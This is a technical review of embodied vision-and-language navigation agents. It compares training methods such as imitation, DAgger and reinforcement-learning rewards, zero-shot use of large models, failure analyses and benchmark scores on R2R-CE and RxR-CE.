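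In the Progress-Think experiments, an agent that learned to reconstruct whole instructions has the same four scores as MapDream's version without a map. If they are the same agent, the two studies allow a rough comparison from a shared starting success rate of 37.7%. Before reinforcement learning, written progress raised success to 41.4% and a map raised it to 42.2%, nearly the same gain.

AwareVLN reasons about its own state and progress at important decision points. According to the comparison in *GroundingVLN*, it succeeds in 65.4% of R2R-CE runs and 67.6% of RxR-CE runs. NaVILA succeeds in 54.0% of R2R-CE runs. AwareVLN uses NaVILA's 13.1 million training examples and adds 1.9 million of its own, so its 11.4-point gain over NaVILA combines the effects of the reasoning and the extra data. Most of the gain comes from reaching the goal area more often, since the share of runs that reach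 it but fail to stop there fell only from 8.5% to 8.1%.

### Whether progress tracking is the main fault

Dividing the instruction into clear subtasks hardly helps GroundingVLN. Without the division, its score falls from 69.9% to 68.1%, a difference of about 33 of the 1,839 R2R-CE runs, which could be due to chance. If losing track of the instruction were the main reason agents fail, the division should help much more.

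The test removed the list of subtasks, but the agent still estimated its progress in a separate reasoning step and could read the original instruction, which gives the stages in order. The result is therefore evidence that this agent doesn't need a separate list, but not that it can work without tracking its progress.

The stopping gap doesn't show how much progress errors contribute to failure either. GroundingVLN never comes within 3 metres of the goal in 25.2% of runs, which account for 84% of its failures. Progress errors may still cause some of these failures, because an agent that skips a turn can end up in the wrong part of the building.

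Evidence from other agents is mixed on how much tracking progress helps. NavForesee did much worse without its planning task, which included summarising the completed part of the instruction, and in Progress-Think, written descriptions of progress raised the weak agent's score by 8.4 points. But SparseNav gained only 1.8 points from tracking completed parts, and CanTest attributed no more than a fifth of failures to memory. The CoFL-S agents always received the correct part of the instruction and still failed in most runs.

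These results make it unlikely that progress tracking is the main fault in every agent. They fit better with the view that keeping a list of subtasks is easy, but judging whether one is complete is hard. That judgement depends on recognising the sofa and remembering where it was.

To test how much GroundingVLN's errors in tracking progress reduce its success, researchers could give it the correct current subtask at every decision, just as an ideal path follower gives an agent perfect motion. If success barely rose, perception or the choice of goals would be better targets for improvement.

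## Training reasoning and motion to fit each other

A high-level model learns from examples to recognise the sofa, judge its progress and place its goals. Most of these examples show an agent on the right route, but in use the agent sometimes leaves it. The model also has to learn which goals its motion module can reach, which text alone doesn't teach.

### Imitation and the first mistake

Training usually starts with imitation, also called behaviour cloning or supervised fine-tuning. A simulated agent walks the reference path, and at each step t the builder records the images and the correct decision a*ₜ. Training then minimises

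L = −Σ log π(a*ₜ | o≤ₜ, I)

which makes the recorded decisions more probable. The simulator supplies the correct movements cheaply, but all the observations come from the reference path. If the agent turns into a bedroom instead of the living room, it sees a view that no example covered, and no example showed it how to get back.

If an agent cannot recover from mistakes, the number of steps it spends off the route grows faster than the route's length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the route at each step and never finds its way back. On a typical R2R-CE path of 56 actions, it spends an average of 13 steps off the route. On a path twice as long, it spends 45. An agent that made mistakes equally often but corrected each one at the next step would spend an average of about half a step off the route on the 56-action path.

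Aux-Think's builders blamed this same gap between training and use for the collapse of written reasoning.

### Corrections for wrong turns

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, adds examples from the places the agent itself reaches:

1. Train the agent by imitation.
2. Let it navigate using its own decisions, including the wrong ones.
3. At every place it reaches, ask an expert for the correct decision.
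4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain, and repeat.

In a simulator, the expert is usually a path planner with the full map. For route instructions, the planner also needs a rule for where to send the agent. If the agent is in the bedroom and the planner takes the shortest path to the second door, the correction may skip the sofa and teach the agent to ignore part of the instruction. Sending the agent back to the first unfinished part of the route avoids this.

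Training agents that write out their reasoning requires corrected reasoning as well as corrected movements. A planner can supply a movement such as "turn around", but the reasoning for it, such as "This is a bedroom, so I have not reached the living room yet", has to come from another source.

A variant of this approach deliberately adds mistakes to the training data. This doesn't require a trained agent, but the added mistakes may differ from the ones the agent later makes. *ABot-N0* (2026), from Alibaba's AMAP CV Lab, describes an agent trained for five navigation tasks, including following instructions and walking to a given position. Some training examples for the position task start off the path or close to a collision, so the agent learns to recover. Its successor, described in *ABot-N1* (2026), learned from correct routes and from what its builders call DAgger runs, which contain controlled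 errors and recoveries. Neither agent has a published comparison with a version trained without recoveries.

### Scoring the agent's own answers

Reinforcement learning replaces the answer to copy with a score. The model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many recent agents use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same input. An answer with score r has the advantage

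A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average score and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the model answers eight times, and four answers score 0.6 and four score 0. Both r̄ and σ are then 0.3, so the better answers have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

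Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLN-R1*, applied GRPO to 20,000 examples after training a 7-billion-parameter model by imitation on 1.8 million. The model predicts the next six actions, and the reward is

R = Σ γᵏ · mₖ, for k from 0 to 5

where mₖ is 1 if prediction k matches the recorded action and 0 otherwise. The factor γ is below 1, so later actions count for less. R2R-CE success depended heavily on how the reward treated the six actions.

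| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 24.9% |
| All or nothing | 23.8% |
| Every matching action counts equally | 25.0% |
| Later actions count less, falling linearly | 28.3% |
| Later actions count less, falling exponentially | 30.2% |

Switching to reinforcement learning with a crude reward brought no improvement. The exponential version probably works better because the next action is usually clear, while several actions may be acceptable five steps ahead.

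The same method helped the agent adapt to RxR-CE. After imitation training on R2R alone, the agent succeeded in 14.9% of RxR-CE runs. GRPO with 10,000 RxR examples raised this to 22.7%, while imitation training on R2R and all 1.2 million RxR examples raised it to 19.5%.

Even so, VLN-R1's reward compares each answer with the action taken at that point in a recording. The model is trained on its own answers but not on the situations they lead to, so it still doesn't learn what to do in the bedroom.

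Online reinforcement learning lets the agent act on its answers during training. The 8-billion-parameter agent in Mistral AI's *Robostral Navigate* was trained this way after first learning by imitation. Mistral AI reports that trial and error taught it to explore and to recover from failures, which raised its success rate by 3.2%. The final agent succeeds in 76.6% of R2R-CE runs using one colour camera. The gain is smaller than VLN-R1's, but an agent that already succeeds in most runs has fewer failures left to remove.

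In *EvolveNav*, Lin, Nie and colleagues apply a related idea to the reasoning itself. They argue that perfect reasoning labels don't exist for navigation, and that a model trained only to copy imperfect ones may overfit. Their agent first learns from reasoning in a fixed format, which also makes it reason faster. It then trains repeatedly on reasoning it has written, which gives it more varied examples. Because this reasoning can also repeat the model's mistakes, an additional task teaches it to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. EvolveNav outperformed earlier agents based on language models on four benchmarks, including R2R and REVERIE.

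### How GroundingVLN's reward works

Imitation treats a pixel goal as text, which measures distance poorly because coordinates such as 499 and 500 differ in every digit even though they mark almost the same place. Li and colleagues reduce this problem during imitation by adding a penalty for the numerical distance between coordinates. A second stage, grounded and execution-aware reinforcement learning (GEAR), then scores where a goal would take the robot.

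For each training decision, GEAR builds a map over the image that gives every possible pixel goal a quality score. It back-projects the pixel to a point in the building and measures three errors:

- **Route deviation**, d: the point's sideways distance from the reference path.
- **Progress error**, Δs: how far the point falls short of the correct target or overshoots it, measured along the path.
- **Endpoint error**, e: the straight-line distance between the point and the correct target.

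The errors overlap, but each catches something the others can miss. Where the path doubles back around a wall, for example, a point on the wrong side may be 1 metre from the target in a straight line and 6 metres away along the path. The quality of a valid point is

Q = 0.25 exp(−d² / 2(0.5κ)²) + 0.35 exp(−Δs² / 2(0.75)²) + 0.40 exp(−e² / 2κ²)

where κ is half the target's distance from the agent in metres, but never below 0.33 or above 1. For targets at least 2 metres away, κ is 1. For nearer targets it shrinks, so GEAR tolerates less route deviation and endpoint error.

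Suppose the correct target is the floor beside the sofa, 3 metres away, and the model's goal has errors of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 metres. These errors equal the three tolerances, so each exponential is e^(−1/2), or about 0.607.

| Error | Size | Exponential | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route deviation | 0.5 m | 0.607 | 0.25 | 0.152 |
| Progress error | 0.75 m | 0.607 | 0.35 | 0.212 |
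| Endpoint error | 1.0 m | 0.607 | 0.40 | 0.243 |
| Quality Q | | | | 0.607 |

GEAR converts the quality to a goal reward of 2Q − 1, which is 0.21 here. For a decision to move, it then combines three rewards:

R = 0.30 × action + 0.20 × subtask + 0.50 × goal

The action and subtask rewards are each 1 if the model chooses correctly. With both correct and no bonus or penalty, the total is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.21, or 0.61. This equals Q because the formula reduces to R = Q whenever the action and subtask are correct.

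GEAR discards a goal point's quality score and sets its goal reward to −1 if the point is invalid. A point is invalid if the robot can't stand there, if it lies outside the front view, or if it brings the agent less than 0.3 metres further along the route. Points more than 1.5κ metres to the side of the path or with a quality below 0.25 are also invalid.

The next table applies the rules to other answers at the same moment. In each readable answer, the model names the correct subtask.

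| Model's decision | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Move to exactly the right place | 1.00 |
| Move, with the errors above | 0.61 |
| Move to walkable floor far from the route | 0.00 |
| Move to a point on top of the sofa | −0.50 |
| Stop | −0.60 |
| Output that the program can't read | −1.00 |

If the correct target were 1 metre away and the model overshot it with the same three errors, the total would fall from 0.61 to 0.30.

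Decisions to turn or stop use different reward weights, because a target matters less or not at all in them. When the correct decision is to stop, the action counts for 80% of the reward and the subtask for 20%.

GEAR also makes several adjustments for the reasoning:

- A bonus of 0.10 if the decision is correct and the model has tagged every required landmark at a point inside SAM 3's outline of it. For a move, the goal must also have a quality of at least 0.50.
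- A penalty of 0.05 if the opening sentence leaves out or misstates the agent's latest movement.
- A penalty of 0.50 if the model correctly stops but writes that the route is unfinished.
- A penalty of 0.10 for tagging landmarks that aren't in the annotations, if the model also chooses a wrong action or an invalid goal.
- A total reward of −1 if at least 85% of the four-token sequences in the reasoning repeat the previous decision's.

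Accurate landmarks add at most 0.10 to a reward that can reach 1 without them. Li and colleagues give this bonus only for correct decisions because the model that annotated the landmarks sometimes made mistakes. The reward is mainly meant to encourage correct decisions with goals the planner can reach.

The agent doesn't execute its decisions during GEAR training, although the name may suggest that it does. Instead, the reward calculates where a goal would lead. Li and colleagues applied GEAR to 16,000 recorded moments from reference routes, with eight answers for each. GEAR can make the first mistake less likely, but it gives the agent little practice at recovering from one.

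### What the reward stage added

Li and colleagues also tested GroundingVLN without GEAR, and with a simpler version that rewarded goals for being close to the correct pixel. The R2R-CE results were:

| Training after imitation | Success | Oracle success | Gap | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 66.0% | 8.8 | 49.5 |
| Reward based on pixel distance | 66.2% | 73.2% | 7.0 | 60.7 |
| Full GEAR | 69.9% | 74.8% | 4.9 | 64.1 |

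The whole stage added 12.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the landmark tags. The simpler reward, based on pixel distance, produced 9.0 of the 12.7 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on calculating where the robot would end up. Replacing pixel distance with the full map added the other 3.7 points, almost as much as the tags.

The full map probably helps because pixel distance doesn't reflect how serious an error is. The same pixel error can move a goal much further across the floor when the target is distant, or put it on top of a sofa.

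As with the tags, differences between training runs could account for part of the last 3.7 points, but the full 12.7 points are much harder to explain that way.

### Training the two levels together or apart

GEAR changes only the high-level model because GroundingVLN's planner does not learn. If an agent's motion module is learned, the builder must also decide whether to train it together with the high-level model.

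Wei and colleagues trained DualVLN in two stages. They first trained the high-level model to choose pixel goals, then froze it and trained the motion module along with the latent queries that extract the latent goal. When they trained both levels together, the motion module learned much more slowly and the high-level model generalised less well.

A plausible reason is that an untrained motion module sends poor training signals back into the high-level model, which changes features that were already useful. However, the one-stage version also had no explicit pixel goals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of joint training from that of removing these intermediate targets.

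Separate training also allows the two levels to use different amounts of data. DualVLN's motion module performed competitively when trained on 1% of the trajectories collected for the high-level model, and its performance nearly levelled off at 10%. The high-level model kept improving with more varied data. A builder with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on examples for the high-level model.

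A motion module trained separately on perfect goals may handle imperfect ones badly. ABot-N1 trains its reasoning and motion levels separately, but adds noise to the motion module's training goals to prepare it for imperfect ones. For following people, it sometimes gives the module goals from up to four steps earlier, because the slower high-level model's goals are often out of date. For finding objects, it randomly hides the written plan or either of two image points during training, so that the module doesn't rely on a single signal.

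Separating the levels also let them use a simpler motion module, which predicts positions as plain numbers. They argue that this module is unlikely to average the routes on either side of an obstacle, because the high-level model has already chosen a side by marking a point. But a point marked behind a sofa could still leave both sides open.

ABot-N0 shows that joint training can work. Its language model first learned reasoning tasks while the motion module was frozen. The two then trained together, with reasoning examples mixed in at a ratio of about 20% to preserve the earlier skills. Finally, with the language model frozen, the motion module was trained by reinforcement learning to keep off lawns and out of traffic lanes. ABot-N0 reached 66.4% on R2R-CE, but without a separately trained version for comparison, it is unclear whether joint training helped.

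### Forgetting how to answer questions

A model can lose general abilities as it learns to navigate, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues tested for it with MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and MVBench, a similar test with videos.

| Model | MMStar | MVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before navigation training | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| GroundingVLN, trained from it | 57.2% | 45.6% |
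| AwareVLN | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DualVLN's high-level model | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AwareVLN and DualVLN scored near zero because they answered with navigation output. When asked to choose an option, DualVLN's model gave a direction or "STOP". Random guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, so these results show that the models no longer answer in the required form, but not whether they can still recognise what is in a picture. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters would better measure how much of that ability remains.

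Losing the ability to answer questions may not matter for a robot that only follows routes, but it matters if a person wants to ask the robot what it sees or if the builder wants to add another task later.

GroundingVLN may have kept more of its general ability because it trained on fewer examples and continued to write ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues added no general questions to its training to protect that ability. Its average on MVBench fell by 5.4 points, but it improved by 27.5 points at following objects as they change places and by 3.0 at first-person navigation. ABot-N0's training included 1.1 million general questions about images and scenes, partly to prevent forgetting, but its published evaluation covers only navigation.

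### 188,000 examples or 21.9 million

GroundingVLN has a higher success rate on R2R-CE than ABot-N0, 69.9% against 66.4%, even though it was trained on 188,000 examples and ABot-N0 on 21.9 million. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that structured reasoning and well-chosen goals can replace a lot of data, but the comparison depends on what counts as an example.

ABot-N0's data consists of 16.9 million "trajectories" and 5.0 million reasoning examples. For R2R and RxR, each "trajectory" is a single time step. *ABot-N0* explains that its builders split about 30,000 routes from these two datasets into time steps and kept 1.5 million of them. They also made 1.3 million reasoning examples from the same datasets. Much of the remaining data teaches other tasks, such as following people and finding shop entrances. Li and colleagues suggest that each trajectory may contain many steps, which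 would make the difference in data even larger, but this is not the case for the R2R and RxR trajectories.

| What to count | GroundingVLN | ABot-N0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported examples | 188,000 | 21.9 million | 116 |
| Examples from R2R and RxR | 188,000 | 2.8 million | 15 |
| Routes from R2R and RxR | 21,000 | about 30,000 | 1.4 |

GroundingVLN and ABot-N0 learned from a similar number of routes on the task they share. Each GroundingVLN example contains more information, because a teacher model with 397 billion parameters wrote detailed reasoning for it, while an ABot-N0 movement example supplies five waypoints. GroundingVLN also has a newer base model and uses depth for motion, among other differences.

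Robostral Navigate's 400,000 trajectories can't be compared directly with GroundingVLN's 188,000 examples, because each trajectory is a whole route. If these routes were as long as a typical R2R-CE path, splitting them into steps would produce about 22 million examples. The trajectories cover 6,000 scenes, compared with 61 buildings in the training portions of R2R and RxR.

Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because the count depends on how steps are grouped into training examples. If every step is a separate example, the instruction and earlier images are repeated each time. Mistral AI instead put each whole route into one sequence and used a mask to prevent information from leaking between steps. This cut training tokens by a factor of 22 while keeping every step as a training target.

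Comparisons that avoid these totals give better evidence for structure. When trained only on R2R, GroundingVLN succeeded in 59.9% of RxR-CE runs, AwareVLN in 39.8% and NaVILA in 34.3%. VLN-R1 used about ten times as many examples as GroundingVLN from the same two datasets and reached only 30.2% on R2R-CE, although it started from an older model.

GroundingVLN's structure alone doesn't explain its lead over ABot-N0. After training with imitation only, it scored 57.2%, more than 9 points behind ABot-N0. It also benefits from more data, since adding the RxR examples raised its RxR-CE success from 59.9% to 75.1%.

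ABot-N1 combines written reasoning with pixel goals and trains on about 30 million examples, counting those for each level separately. It scored 70.9% on R2R-CE, 1 point above GroundingVLN, and 73.9% on RxR-CE, 1.2 points below it. Training on all five tasks worked better than tuning for instruction following, which scored 68.3% and 70.9%. Examples of finding objects or following people can therefore help an agent follow routes, even though they contain no route instructions.

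Robostral Navigate also chooses points in the image, and it has the highest R2R-CE score of these agents. Its builders had far more routes and buildings than Li and colleagues, but they kept the precise spatial goal. For a team limited to the public R2R and RxR routes, GroundingVLN's results favour improving the annotations and adding a reinforcement-learning stage before collecting data on a large scale. GroundingVLN's imitation stage took about 8 hours on eight H200 processors, and GEAR took another 20 hours.

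## Using a general-purpose model without navigation training

The trained agents described so far learned from thousands of recorded routes to connect reasoning with motion. A zero-shot agent uses a general-purpose model without this training. If it still follows routes well, the gap between reasoning and motion was mostly a weakness of earlier models, and developers may no longer need special designs to fix it.

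Early zero-shot agents gave little sign of this. Open-Nav used GPT-4 to choose among waypoints from a separate predictor. InstructNav used GPT-4 to turn the instruction into a chain of steps and guided movement with a map of promising places. *C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) lists R2R-CE success rates of 19% for Open-Nav and 31% for InstructNav, against 2% for an agent that moves at random. Open-Nav came within 3 metres of the goal in only 23% of runs, so better stopping could have raised its success rate by only about four percentage points.

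SmartWay, an early design, succeeded in 29% of runs with GPT-4o. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran it with newer models in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, and it succeeded in 49% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 65% with Claude Opus 5.5. SmartWay's fixed sequence of steps stayed the same, so most of the 36-point gain from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 presumably came from the models.

### One camera and two tools

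Zhou and colleagues then removed nearly everything that earlier systems had added around the model. Their agent has two tools. "Observe" returns one picture from a forward-facing colour camera, and "step" carries out a list of small movements that the model writes (forward, left, right or stop). The agent gets no depth, map, position or list of places to go. After a movement, it learns only how many actions the tool carried out and how many remain from a limit of 500, so it has to look again to find out what happened.

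In the running example, the model might detect the kitchen doorway on its left, output "left, left, forward, forward, forward", and request another image. It chooses how far to move between images and when to go back and check something.

The researchers tested fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on 100 R2R-CE runs, a random sample that Open-Nav introduced and many later zero-shot studies used. The average success rate over three attempts ranged from 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 83.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.3%. A person using the same two tools succeeded in 94% of the runs. On 100 RxR-CE runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 89% and the human tester in 83%.

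These agents choose their own small movements, so if high-level decisions need precise spatial goals, they should do badly.

### When a definite place to go helps

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that could move only by choosing among waypoints from SmartWay's predictor. Their results can therefore be compared with SmartWay's own using the same model and the same predictor.

| Model | Small movements | Waypoints, model in control | Waypoints, SmartWay's fixed steps |
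|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | 62% |

Waypoints add 38 points for the weakest model and 21 for GPT-5.5, but almost nothing for the strongest three. Opus 5 still failed in 29% of runs, so it had plenty of room to improve. The waypoint predictor uses 360-degree views, so weak models may also have gained from information the single camera lacks. Even so, the missing spatial goal no longer seems to be much of a problem for the strongest models.

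The two right-hand columns differ by 18 to 19 points for each of the three models tested both ways. SmartWay's program controls when the model is called and how its answer is used, whereas the other agents control this themselves. The fixed procedure seems to limit even GPT-5.5. Some of the difference may come from how each system handles earlier images and text, which the researchers did not hold constant.

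*GroundingVLN* also started from Qwen3.5-4B. The model succeeds in 5% of runs with small movements without navigation training, and in 69.9% of the full test after GroundingVLN's training and with its planner. Training and a well-chosen form of decision make a large difference even for a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Opus 5.5 did best when it could choose between small movements and waypoints at any moment, with 85.7% success. Adding software that builds a map and estimates the robot's position from colour and depth images raised this to 88.0%. Without waypoints, the same software left success almost unchanged, at 82.7%.

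### Eighteen failures

Zhou and colleagues examined the 18 failures in one of the three Opus 5.5 attempts, which had 82 successes. Only five of the failed runs ever came within 3 metres of the goal.

| What went wrong | Runs | Came within 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong object or opening | 7 | 1 |
| Followed roughly the right route, then stopped in the wrong place | 5 | 1 |
| Kept widening a search | 4 | 3 |
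| Got stuck on the building's geometry | 2 | 0 |

Eleven failures occurred in just three buildings with repeated architecture, six of them in a palace museum. The model failed all three attempts at half of the 18 instructions, so bad luck is unlikely to explain those failures.

Zhou and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The main one, which they blame for 11 runs, is that the agent commits to the most obvious match at a junction and never reverses the choice. In one run, the instruction directed the agent to a fire extinguisher near the start of a long red carpet that ran through six rooms. The agent followed the carpet looking only ahead, and never turned to inspect the early rooms where the goal was. At step 107 it wrote that it might have gone too far. Later, in an exhibition hall, it wrote that the goal might have been near the first doorway, but it kept searching ahead. It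 stopped at a fire extinguisher 34 metres from the right one, with 223 actions unused.

The second link, from reasoning to decision, failed here. The agent's doubt was correct and it could still have gone back, but it did not change its route. The same problem also occurred on a smaller scale. In 15 of the 18 failures, the agent stopped even though it stated in its closing message that it could not confirm its arrival.

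The other cause is that the agent isn't told when a movement fails. If the robot walks into a door frame, the step tool still reports every movement as carried out. One agent climbed the correct stairs, turned the right way, and then got stuck at the threshold of the goal's room. It received the same picture from step 87 to step 191, misread it as a view from the hallway, and gave up 8.9 metres from the goal.

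This fault is in the interface and should be easy to fix, but fixing it may not help much. Blocked movements occurred in ten of the failed runs and directly caused only two of the failures. The mapping software estimates the robot's position, which should reveal blocked steps, yet adding it alone raised success by less than half a point.

The two causes directly account for 13 failures, but not for the other five, in which the agent stopped in the wrong place. Opus 5.5 itself made these diagnoses by reading the logs and images in separate sessions, and no person checked them independently. The distances and the concentration in three buildings come from the simulator and don't depend on the model's judgement.

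### GPT-6 Astra with and without a fixed procedure

In September 2026, two studies tested GPT-6 Astra in very different setups. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same two tools as Zhou and colleagues, with one colour camera and the same 100 runs. Averaged over three attempts, the model succeeded in 75.7% of runs with the medium reasoning setting and 81.3% with the highest.

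The 5.7-point difference is larger than the variation between attempts, though it amounts to only about six instructions. More reasoning helped here, whereas in *Aux-Think* it badly hurt a small trained agent's performance. The model was still unreliable with the extra reasoning. Over all six attempts, it always succeeded on 62 instructions, always failed on 8, and had mixed results on 30.

GPT-6 Astra could follow some kinds of instructions that weaker models fail to follow. At the highest setting, it succeeded in 95.2% of runs on 14 instructions that identify a target by its order, such as "the second room", and in 74.4% of runs on 13 instructions that place the target relative to a landmark. An instruction such as "the second door past the sofa" does both. Both groups are small and their routes may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only weak evidence that landmark instructions are harder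 for the model.

The failures resemble those of Opus 5.5. One instruction ended in a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. In one attempt, the agent found a fireplace and pale seating, reported that it had arrived and stopped 14.5 metres from the goal. It reached the right place in the other two attempts at that setting. In 44 runs, the agent noticed a wrong route or a blocked movement and changed course, and 23 of those runs succeeded.

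Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, instead used a program with a fixed procedure that called the model separately to plan, assess progress, propose movements and judge arrival. The program chose which pictures and notes each call received, and could block a movement or refuse a stop. At the medium setting, on 50 of the same 100 instructions, the agent ended within 3 metres of the goal in 52.0% of runs. It got there and made a stop that the program accepted in only 36.0% of runs. In the other 16.0%, it happened to be near the goal when it ran out of actions, which would normally count as failure.

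Dai, Wu and Zhu found that the model's judgements were often sound but did not always lead the agent to make progress or stop properly. In one run, the model correctly reported that the agent had completed a turn and still had to go through a doorway. But the agent kept turning and never went through, partly because the program had blocked forward movement in that direction after an earlier failure.

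The other study appears to include the same route, since both studies number it 116 and describe a destination with a tub and sink. In that study, the model controlled its own movements, crossed the bedroom and stopped 0.1 metres from the goal. It also had the highest reasoning setting and a limit of 500 actions instead of 100, so the procedure may not be the only reason for the difference. The 100-action limit certainly hurt, since 29 of the 50 runs reached it. But the stalled run doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can't connect a correct judgement to a movement, because the surrounding program played a large part in the failure.

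A program can also support the model without taking control. *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a map drawn from depth images and a memory that the model edits. The model chooses a destination by pointing at the map, and a planner takes it there. This agent succeeded in 81.0% of the 100 R2R-CE runs, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's one-camera result at the medium setting and equal to its result at the highest setting. Without a matched test, it is unclear how much the map and memory contribute.

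### Why a small model still needs structure

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structure over Reasoning*, make the opposite case with Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. They found that the model usually judged correctly whether a single view looked like the goal. But its choices among unexplored directions were little better than random, and its distance estimates hardly varied. Their agent therefore uses the model to answer narrow questions and leaves most of the navigation to a program.

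At each step, the model scores 12 views from 0 to 4 for how likely the goal is to lie that way. The program converts these scores to a scale from −1 to +1 and spreads them over the visible floor. It keeps a belief b(x) about whether the goal is at each place x, and updates it in proportion to

b(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where s(x) is the latest score for that place and β sets how strongly one look counts. β shrinks when the agent looks again from the same spot, so that repeated views don't pass for independent evidence. The program also spreads 1% of the belief evenly over the map, which lets the agent recover from a wrong early impression. It then picks a waypoint by weighing this belief against travel distance and the chance of seeing somewhere new. For route instructions, the model can also suggest which unexplored area to try.

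The program accepts the model's vote to stop only if the current position scores nearly as well as the best one so far. If the budget is running out, the agent goes back to that best position.

The researchers tested the agent on VLNVerse, a newer simulated benchmark in which agents jump between waypoints, so its scores aren't comparable with those from R2R-CE. On route instructions, the agent succeeded in 36.2% of runs, compared with 27.1% for the best of four agents that let the same model choose every move. With a higher limit of 40 steps, it succeeded in 42.1%. A version that never stopped passed within 3 metres of the goal in 77.4% of runs but ended there in only 21.0%, so the stopping rules account for half of the agent's success.

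Li, Zhao and colleagues then tried 13 ways of giving the model more responsibility, and none helped reliably. Success fell from 42.1% to 31.9% when they doubled the model's allowance for reasoning, and to 29.8% when they had it work through the instruction in parts. The other 11 changes affected success by no more than 7 points, which is how much identical runs can vary.

C²Nav limits the model differently, by asking it only to make comparisons. The model ranks a few views the robot could move towards, decides whether the scene better fits the current or next part of the instruction, and compares the present place with an earlier one before stopping. The program handles distances, turns and thresholds. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the model, Zheng and colleagues replaced one comparison at a time with a direct question and kept the rest of the agent unchanged.

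| Question asked directly | R2R-CE success |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Which direction to take | 12% |
| How far the instruction has progressed | 28% |
| Whether the agent has arrived | 21% |

The 19-point loss for direction is far too large to be due to chance in 100 runs, while the 3-point loss for progress could easily be. So the form of the question matters a great deal for this model.

With GPT-5.5, however, C²Nav succeeded in 44% of runs, while the same model with two tools and one camera succeeded in 46.0%. C²Nav's comparisons, depth sensor and position estimates had no visible benefit. GPT-5.5 did benefit from waypoints when it stayed in control. It apparently needed help finding places to go, but much less help choosing among them.

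These results show the disconnection mostly in smaller and earlier models. A builder who has to use a 4-billion-parameter model still needs to add structure, training or both to address it. With the strongest models, the same structure can do more harm than good. These models still fail when several places fit the instruction, and they don't reliably backtrack when their output expresses doubt.

### What the current scores can support

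The table lists the highest published R2R-CE results covered here, with earlier trained agents for comparison. Zero-shot scores come from the shared sample of 100 runs, but researchers usually score trained agents on the full test of 1,839.

| Agent | Navigation training | Runs | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, optional waypoints and mapping | none known | 100 | 88.0% | 75.4 |
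| Claude Fable 5.1, two tools | none known | 100 | 83.0% | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two tools | none known | 100 | 82.3% | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | none known | 100 | 81.3% | 71.5 |
| EmbodiedBrain | none known | 100 | 81.0% | 70.2 |
| Robostral Navigate | yes | 1,839 | 76.6% | 74.2 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | yes | 1,839 | 72.1% | 66.6 |
| ABot-N1 | yes | 1,839 | 70.9% | not listed |
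| GroundingVLN | yes | 1,839 | 69.9% | 64.1 |

Mistral AI announced the 76.6% success rate for Robostral Navigate. The company's technical report gives 77.4% and the SPL in the table. That SPL is higher than those of the zero-shot agents that use only two tools, so Robostral Navigate may take more direct routes even though it succeeds less often.

A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty. For a success share p in n runs, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

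(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 82 successes in 100 runs, this comes to 73.3–88.3%. The same formula gives about 75–79% for Robostral Navigate and 68–72% for GroundingVLN. Opus 5.5 with two tools is therefore probably better than GroundingVLN at this test, but its lead over Robostral Navigate could be an accident of which 100 instructions are in the sample.

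Averaging three attempts reduces the effect of chance in each run, but the attempts all use the same 100 instructions. The formula also treats runs as independent, although they come from only ten buildings and the failures cluster in a few of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The sample shows no sign of being unusually easy. In the results collected by Dai, Wu and Zhu, two older trained agents, ETPNav and BEVBert, each scored only one point higher on the sample than on the full test.

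Several papers claim larger leads than the table supports because they leave out strong rivals:

- *GroundingVLN* calls its 69.9% the state of the art, but omits ABot-N1, Qwen-RobotNav, Robostral Navigate and every recent general-purpose model.
- Dai, Sun and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra 9.2 points above the best trained agent and 15.3 above the best zero-shot one. They leave out Robostral Navigate, which cuts the first lead to under 5 points. They also leave out the scores of Zhou and colleagues, whose setup they follow and whose Fable 5.1 result is higher.
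- Du and colleagues omit Robostral Navigate too, and list the best two-tool agent at 78.0%, below the 83.0% that Zhou and colleagues now report.
- Zhou and colleagues include Robostral Navigate but not GroundingVLN. This hardly affects their conclusions, because GroundingVLN scores lower.

On RxR-CE, the order among trained agents changes. Qwen-RobotNav-8B leads with 76.5%, and Robostral Navigate and GroundingVLN tie at 75.1%.

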